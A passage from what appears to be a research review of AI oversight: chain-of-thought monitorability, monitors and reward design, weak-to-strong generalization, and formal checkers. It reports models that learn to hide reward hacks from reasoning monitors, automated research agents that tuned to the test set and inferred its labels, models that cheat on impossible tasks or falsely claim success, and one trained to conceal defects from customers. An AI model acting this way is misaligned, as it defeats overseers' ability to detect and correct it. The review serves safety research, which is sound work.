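
Training can move a policy out of the region where its monitor is competent without changing its answers. Suppose a policy sometimes writes programs that exploit a flaw in their tests, and its reasoning mentions 90% of these exploits. After more training, it writes the same programs at the same rates, but its reasoning mentions only 20% of the exploits. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions of programs is zero, yet a monitor that relies on these mentions, and catches all of them, now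 misses 80% of the exploits instead of 10%. Measuring the divergence over the reasoning as well would detect the change but wouldn't show whether it helped or hurt the monitor.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning by mistake

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which are quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

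During training, the model's use of hacking-related terms, a measure of how openly it discussed shortcuts, fell by 61%. But traits associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who tracked only the language of the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

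In a comparable run after Google had stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, although the evidence is one small run and one comparison.

A calculation shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose honest work on a hard problem earns an average reward of 0.3, a hack earns 1, and the penalty for a hack that the monitor detects is also 1. A hack that the model openly discusses in its reasoning then earns 0, less than honest work, while an unmentioned hack that the monitor misses still earns 1. Training therefore favours unmentioned hacks. Without the penalty, both kinds of hack earn 1, so the reward does not favour leaving hacks unmentioned.

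### What developers give up by keeping the verdict out

Leaving the monitor's verdict out of the reward keeps the monitor useful as a source of evidence, but hacking still earns more reward than honest work. Developers have to remove that advantage some other way, such as by repairing the tests or changing the task. Until they do, the policy may keep learning to hack even though the monitor can see it.

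Developers who leave a monitor's verdict out of the reward give up a real but temporary improvement. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems, with a monitor's verdict as part of the reward. The model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then went back to hacking, and its reasoning no longer revealed the hacks. A developer could in principle stop at step 400, but finding that point requires a way to recognise hacks without the monitor. For this, the experiment used a test that the model never saw.

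The rule covers only the reasoning. Developers can still train final answers to be easy for a weaker model to check, as in prover-verifier games. However, this training may also affect the reasoning, since the same model writes both.

### Losing the link through a flawed reward

A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor even when the monitor's verdict is kept out of the reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models on rewards that depended only on the final output but favoured something other than what the prompt asked for. For each task they also trained a control model on the correct reward. A monitor then read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

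They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of responses from the model with the flawed reward that it flagged by the share of responses from the control model that it left unflagged. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags half of all responses at random scores 0.25. The table gives averages over three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

| Task in the prompt | What the flawed reward favoured | Responses that hacked | Monitor's score |
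|---|---|---|---|
| Write a response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.32 |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the one from Gemini | 98% | 0.02 |
| Solve a coding problem | Passing some tests but not all | 62% | 0.17 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. The reasoning mostly covered the task as the prompt stated it, while the output matched what the reward favored. On the first task, for example, the reasoning included plans to stay within the word limit, but the outputs were up to three times that length. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words.

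Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor raised the average score by only 0.12. Detection did not improve on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response, and a stronger monitor cannot recover information that the reasoning does not contain.

The effect also did not require an open contradiction between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the score fell for two models and rose for the third, whose reasoning listed many topics to cover, which suggested a long answer.

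These rewards were extreme. The coding reward, for instance, gave no credit to a program that passed every test. Real flawed rewards usually credit good work too, so the hack rates are little guide to ordinary training. A monitor that saw the outputs could also have caught the overlong responses by counting words. But Anwar and colleagues found a similar loss with milder flaws. One reward accepted correct answers to maths problems along with certain wrong ones, and another accepted any formal version of a theorem that compiled. The monitor's accuracy still dropped sharply in both settings, even though it was not part of the reward.

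### Teaching the model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy, *reward description training*, which does not require knowing the flaw in advance:

1. Train the model once, storing its outputs and their rewards along the way.
2. Show another language model the outputs for the five prompts with the most varied rewards, and ask it for eight guesses at what the reward favours.
3. Keep the guess that most increases the original model's reward when added to its prompt.
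4. Restart training from the original model. Add the description to the prompt for half of the responses, but update the model as if the description had not been there, so that it learns to state the objective unprompted.

The share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%, and its average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The share of responses that hacked the reward fell only from 87% to 79%, because the reward was still wrong. False alarms also increased. On the judging task, the monitor began to flag control models that were correctly following their reward, because it looked suspicious to score two responses equally regardless of quality.

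The description may be more useful to the developers than to the monitor. According to one generated description, the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality". A developer who read that could fix the reward.

### The mutual-information objective

Anwar and colleagues take a more general approach, which is to reward reasoning for carrying information about the output. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. Their measure is the conditional mutual information,

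I(O; Z | X) = average of log [π(O | X, Z) / π(O | X)]

where π(O | X, Z) is the probability of the output given the prompt and the reasoning, and π(O | X) is its probability given the prompt alone. The measure is zero if reading the reasoning does nothing to help predict the output.

A monitor usually needs to predict only one property of the output, Y, such as whether a program is a hack. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy, compared with reading only the prompt, by at most

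√(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about Y, for example, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. They also split the total information into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

If the total is zero, the reasoning cannot help any monitor. But a large total does not guarantee that the reasoning will help, because all the information may be in the last term. For example, the reasoning might determine a program's variable names but reveal nothing about whether the program is a hack.

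The method turns the measure into a reward by sampling several responses to the same prompt and calculating how probable each output is given each response's reasoning. Suppose one of four outputs has a probability of 0.6 given its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the others. The average is 0.25, so the output scores log(0.6/0.25), or about 0.88. If all four probabilities were equal, it would score zero. The method divides the score by the output's length to remove the advantage of long outputs. The calculation needs no labels or monitor.

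### Preventing the loss during training

Anwar and colleagues added this reward to training that already used a flawed task reward and the monitor's verdict. The monitor's accuracy stayed high on the programming, maths and theorem tasks. The model stopped hacking in programming and never began to hack in maths. It hacked less on the theorem task but did not stop. In programming and maths, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did under a comparison method, which used true labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict.

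An AI judge also rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for *legibility* (how easily a person can follow it) and *coverage* (how completely it accounts for the answer). Legibility was above 3.9 in every setting, including the runs where the monitor failed. In maths, coverage was nearly the same for the policy trained to satisfy the monitor (3.27) and the policy trained with the information reward (3.33), although the monitor judged the second policy much more accurately. Reasoning can therefore look clear and complete after its link to the output has weakened.

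A model could exploit the information reward, for instance by copying its answer into its reasoning. When prompts described how the reward worked, a 120-billion-parameter model copied answers more often, but a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses.

### Repairing reasoning after the damage

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in a separate stage after other training, with no task reward and no monitor. They change the training to concentrate on the least informative reasoning, so a policy gains nothing by improving cases that are already clear. They also limit the chi-squared divergence between the new and original policies' π(O | X, Z).

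That limit applies to the output given the reasoning, not to the output overall. Without it, a policy could make its reasoning more informative by giving phrases new meanings that no monitor would understand. The limit discourages this but still lets the policy change how often it produces each kind of reasoning.

The researchers damaged the reasoning of three models in different ways, then tried to repair it. One was a programming model that had been trained against a monitor. The table compares the full method with a version without the limit, and with a reward for longer reasoning.

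| | Damaged policy | Full method | No limit | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that hacked | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% | 64.4% |
| Programs that passed every test | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% | 26.5% |
| Hacks flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% | 3.9% |
| Other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 3.0% |

With the full method, hacks that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the policy hacking less, rather than the monitor detecting hacks better. The damaged policy could already write correct code when its reasoning led to it, and training made such reasoning more common. The length reward produced equally long reasoning but hardly helped the monitor.

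The second model had learned to conceal product defects from customers after training on documents that described a monitor. Repair reduced its outright denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. The third model had been trained to keep its reasoning short. Repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions used in training, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on other subjects and 24% on competition maths. The recovery figures come from ratings of coverage and legibility, which had failed to reveal the damage in the earlier maths experiment.

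*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports in its abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the loss. That description fits the customer-service model but not the programming model, where the monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks.

The method also helped undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of a model's reasoning and predicted whether the model's answer would be safe. The method raised the monitor's balanced accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points.

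### Leaving reasoning alone or training it

The case for keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward is the stronger of the two. Google's accident and the programming experiment both show what happens when developers include it, and leaving it out takes no extra computation. Doing so does require care, since Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic.

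But the rule removes only one cause of the loss, and others are growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from UK AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) cites safety researchers who say that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text.

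Training for readability might offset these trends, but Anwar and colleagues have not established whether the gains persist after further reinforcement learning or when a model adapts to evade monitoring. Their experiments used single responses, and scoring agents that take many steps would require much more computation. The objective addresses only missing information, so it does not make difficult reasoning easier to follow or keep a monitor from misreading a clear statement.

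Developers can train for informative reasoning and still keep a monitor out of training to test the result, because the information reward does not use the monitor's verdict. The test needs tasks on which they can identify hacks independently, since a rising information score is no longer evidence of monitorability once training has targeted it. For now, the evidence favours using readability training to repair a loss of monitorability that such tests have found, and keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward throughout.

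## Recovering capability that the restriction gives up

Every restriction on a policy rules out some good outputs. For example, training a prover for a weak verifier lowered the prover's accuracy on maths problems, and MONA gives up useful plans that the overseer would not foresee. Developers can recover part of this loss by improving the overseer, either by retraining it or by passing hard cases to a stronger judge. They can also relax the restriction when failures prove rare, or train the policy on easy tasks and rely on the results carrying over to hard ones. If an exact checker exists, they can use it in place of the overseer.

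### Adjusting caution to the observed failure rate

A fixed restriction has to be strict enough for the worst conditions developers expect, so it is too strict the rest of the time. Conformal decision theory adjusts the restriction during use. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for systems such as a robot that has to cross a busy area without hitting pedestrians.

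The system keeps a caution level, λ. After each action it observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 is a safe action and 1 a complete failure. It then changes λ by

η × (loss − α)

where α is the target failure rate and η sets the size of the steps. (The 2023 paper reverses the sign, so that a larger λ means bolder behaviour.) With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a failure raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 safe actions to offset one failure.

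The guarantee comes from adding up these changes. After T actions,

final λ − starting λ = η × (total loss − αT)

and dividing by ηT gives

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ)/(ηT)

The last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided that λ cannot keep rising. This condition holds if the system always takes a safe fallback action when λ is above some threshold, because λ then falls. If that threshold is 1 and λ starts at 0, then with the settings above, the average loss exceeds the target by at most 11 percentage points after 100 actions and 0.11 points after 10,000.

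Unlike the guarantees for selective evaluation, this one holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, so new situations need not resemble old ones. In practice, η must also be large enough for the system to react in time. In simulations, the robot collided with people when η was too low.

### A test in text-based games

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied the rule to language-model agents. The main agent gives each available action a utility score, U. Several weaker overseers score the actions too, and a penalty, Δ, adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the fallback. The system takes the action with the highest

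U − λ × Δ

Suppose the fallback has a utility of 3, and another action has a utility of 8 and a penalty of 10. The system takes the other action when λ is below 0.5, and the fallback when λ is 0.5 or higher.

Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting other characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main agent. Five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each looked for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The figures are averages over ten 100-step runs.

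| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target recovered 44% of the reward that the agent lost by always taking the fallback. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target recovered all of the lost reward, although rewards varied widely between runs.

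The setup favoured the method. These games have no option to do nothing, so the fallback was whichever action had the fewest violations by Sonnet 4.5's count. A real system would seldom know in advance which action was least harmful. Sonnet 4.5 was also the agent, so its counts, which the loss relied on too, may share the agent's blind spots. The loss was the number of avoidable violations, which can exceed 1 on a single step, whereas the theorem covers only losses up to 1.

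### Failures that nobody notices

The rule works only if the overseer can recognize failures after they happen. This is often easier than predicting them. A reviewer who could not predict that a change would crash a program can still see the crash. But hindsight helps little when the failure is a persuasive false argument that nobody ever tests.

If the overseer notices only a fraction d of the failures, the rule holds the observed rate near α while the true rate approaches α/d. With a target of 5% and an overseer that notices one failure in five, the true rate can reach 25%. If the overseer notices none, λ falls after every action and the system becomes steadily less cautious. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the observed losses average out, and that a delay of up to D steps adds at most D/T to the bound. If the overseer always misses the same kind of failure, its errors do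 not average out, which makes this case harder.

Weak overseers also reduce capability. If they score a harmful action almost the same as the fallback, only a very high λ will block it, and a high λ also blocks harmless actions that the overseers score differently from the fallback. If they score the harmful action and the fallback identically, no λ blocks the harmful action and the guarantee fails.

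The rule also controls only the long-run rate of failures. A 5% target permits about 50 failures in 1,000 actions, no matter how serious each one is. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the rule is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It fits work in which a single failure does little damage and is soon discovered.

### Learning from easier tasks and weaker teachers

Developers can train a policy only on tasks the overseer can judge and rely on it to apply what it learned to harder ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. *DART* (2026) traces the idea to Sun and colleagues, who asked in 2024 how models that learn only from human labels could solve problems harder than those in their training data. In the closely related *weak-to-strong generalization*, which Burns and colleagues studied in 2023, a strong model learns from a weaker model's error-prone labels. *Selective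 Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that researchers usually assume the strong model already represents the task well, so the weak labels only have to bring out abilities it already has.

The standard measure is the *performance gap recovered*,

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 70% when trained on the teacher's labels but would reach 80% with true labels, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

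In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days and cost about $18,000.

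The 97% figure probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. When the researchers tried two of the methods on maths and coding tasks, one worked on both and the other failed on code. A further test on Anthropic's production training system, with Claude Sonnet 4, gained half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they drew out the larger model's preferences badly, and do not regard the result as a fundamental limit.

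The coding task also tested easy-to-hard generalization, since the training problems were easy to medium and some test problems were much harder. Agents found shortcuts in this dataset, such as working out which model had written a solution and how often that model was right. Methods that relied on such patterns also did well on the harder problems, so success on those problems does not prove that the student learned to judge code.

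### Whether good behaviour carries over

A model might learn to solve harder problems without staying honest about the ones it cannot solve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks in 29% of samples. The paper adds that such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder.

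Good behaviour can also fail to carry over to a new setting. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. On the benchmarks the agents optimized, the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For every kind of behaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements extended to audits in which another system held long conversations with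 the model and tried to provoke misconduct.

Trained behaviour can therefore extend beyond the tests used to develop it. But the new tests differed from the old ones in format and framing, and people or programs could still grade them. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but each larger model was trained directly, so good behaviour did not have to carry over from a weaker model to a stronger one.

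A more direct test would need tasks that the training overseer cannot judge but someone else can, as in sandwiching. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using finished research projects whose results the model has not seen. Developers could train a model on easy tasks and then measure its accuracy and honesty separately on hard ones. Suppose it solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and admits 95% of its failures on easy tasks but only 40% on hard ones. It would then falsely claim success on 0.5% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, which would suggest that much of its skill had carried over but little of its honesty had.

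Such a test should also give the model chances to cheat in ways the training overseer would have missed, since a model may behave well in front of a competent grader only because the grader would catch it cheating. Developers would have to avoid using the results to choose between training methods, or the test would become another optimization target.

Even a good result would leave the same gap as sandwiching, because nobody can directly measure generalization to tasks that nobody can judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that must design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but the training would be only as good as those tests. The developers would need either a theory that predicts how models generalize or a better way to judge the real task.

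### Exact checkers in mathematics

In some fields, developers can replace the overseer with an exact checker. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Lean's competence region includes every possible proof of a statement written in the language, however strange it looks to a person. A policy can therefore search for proofs with no limit on its distance from a reference policy, and no one needs to follow its reasoning. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) calls mathematics an exceptional case, in which the gap between the true objective and the reward can disappear.

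In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, the release contained 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

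People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false when a, b and c are all zero. People would soon notice that mistake, because Lean would reject any proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the easier statement may have a valid proof.

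Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, Xena found about 38 for which the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture.

Checking a theorem's statement can be a large job in itself. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of code. The proof checker reduces what a reader has to check to the definitions, which take up about 5,600 lines, or 2% of the code, but an error there could change what the theorem means. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked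 the definitions of the most unusual groups. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warns that formalizing everything in a hurry could do lasting damage.

The checker can also have bugs, and training a policy against it would reward proofs that exploit them. *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) reports that developers used AI to search for such bugs, and found and fixed three that could have let Lean accept an invalid proof.

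### Partly formal checks of agents

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean, but parts of them may follow exact rules. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, split the oversight of an agent into parts that need judgement and parts that need only logic:

1. A language model breaks the user's request into simple facts to establish about what the agent did.
2. A program reads facts such as prices and dates directly from the agent's records, and a language model answers questions that need interpretation.
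3. A language model writes the user's requirements as formal rules in Dafny, a language for verifying programs.
4. A logic solver called Z3 determines whether the facts satisfy the rules.

In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day they arrive. The agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The solver accepts the cost but rejects the dates because they differ by one day, which an AI judge might overlook.

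Across three benchmarks and seven agent models, the method was on average 16.6% more accurate than ordinary AI judges. A 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time. The verdicts counted as correct came from a majority vote of three leading language models, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with those models.

Only the last step, where the solver derives a verdict from the extracted facts, is exact. If a verdict depends on ten facts and the system gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, all ten are right only 82% of the time. The solver can't be persuaded because it ignores the agent's explanations, and Zhou and colleagues therefore describe the design as immune to persuasion. But an agent that fabricates a file or a result could still mislead the language model that extracts the facts.

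The rules can also fail to match what the user meant, as in the Paris example. The user asked for a hotel from the day of arrival, but the formal rule requires only that check-in is not before arrival, so a booking that began two days late would pass. A policy trained against such a judge could exploit every gap of this kind.

### Choosing research that people can evaluate

Where no exact checker exists, developers can still choose to give a policy the work that people judge best. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, applies this idea to research on making AI systems safe, and sorts research by how people evaluate it:

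| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear numerical measure | Reducing a model's prediction error |
| Normal science | Experiments, and sometimes formal methods | Testing whether a method of oversight works |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Working out an overall safety strategy |

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a weak one with conceptual research, where disagreements tend to persist. Since much alignment research is experimental, developers could automate that part first. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, on how models generalize and on what happens inside them. The results would help people evaluate conceptual work, so the policy's early research would widen the region in which people could later trust it. Carlsmith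 is cautiously optimistic that AI systems can match top human researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, but expects the full path to safe superintelligence to require conceptual work.

The two projects with automated researchers follow this advice on a small scale, because both chose problems with measurable outcomes. Such outcomes are still less reliable than an exact checker, and agents in both projects cheated. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of the ways their agents cheated. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

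Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the experimental part separates so cleanly, because someone has to decide what a set of experiments implies about a new system's safety. Carlsmith agrees that this is partly a conceptual question. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people judge conceptual questions unreliably, and that training agents for human approval concentrates the agents' mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

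They also warn that studies by similar agents may be wrong together. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If the errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about six times in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption and are all wrong if it is false. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the false assumption, but here developers might discover it only after deploying the dangerous system.
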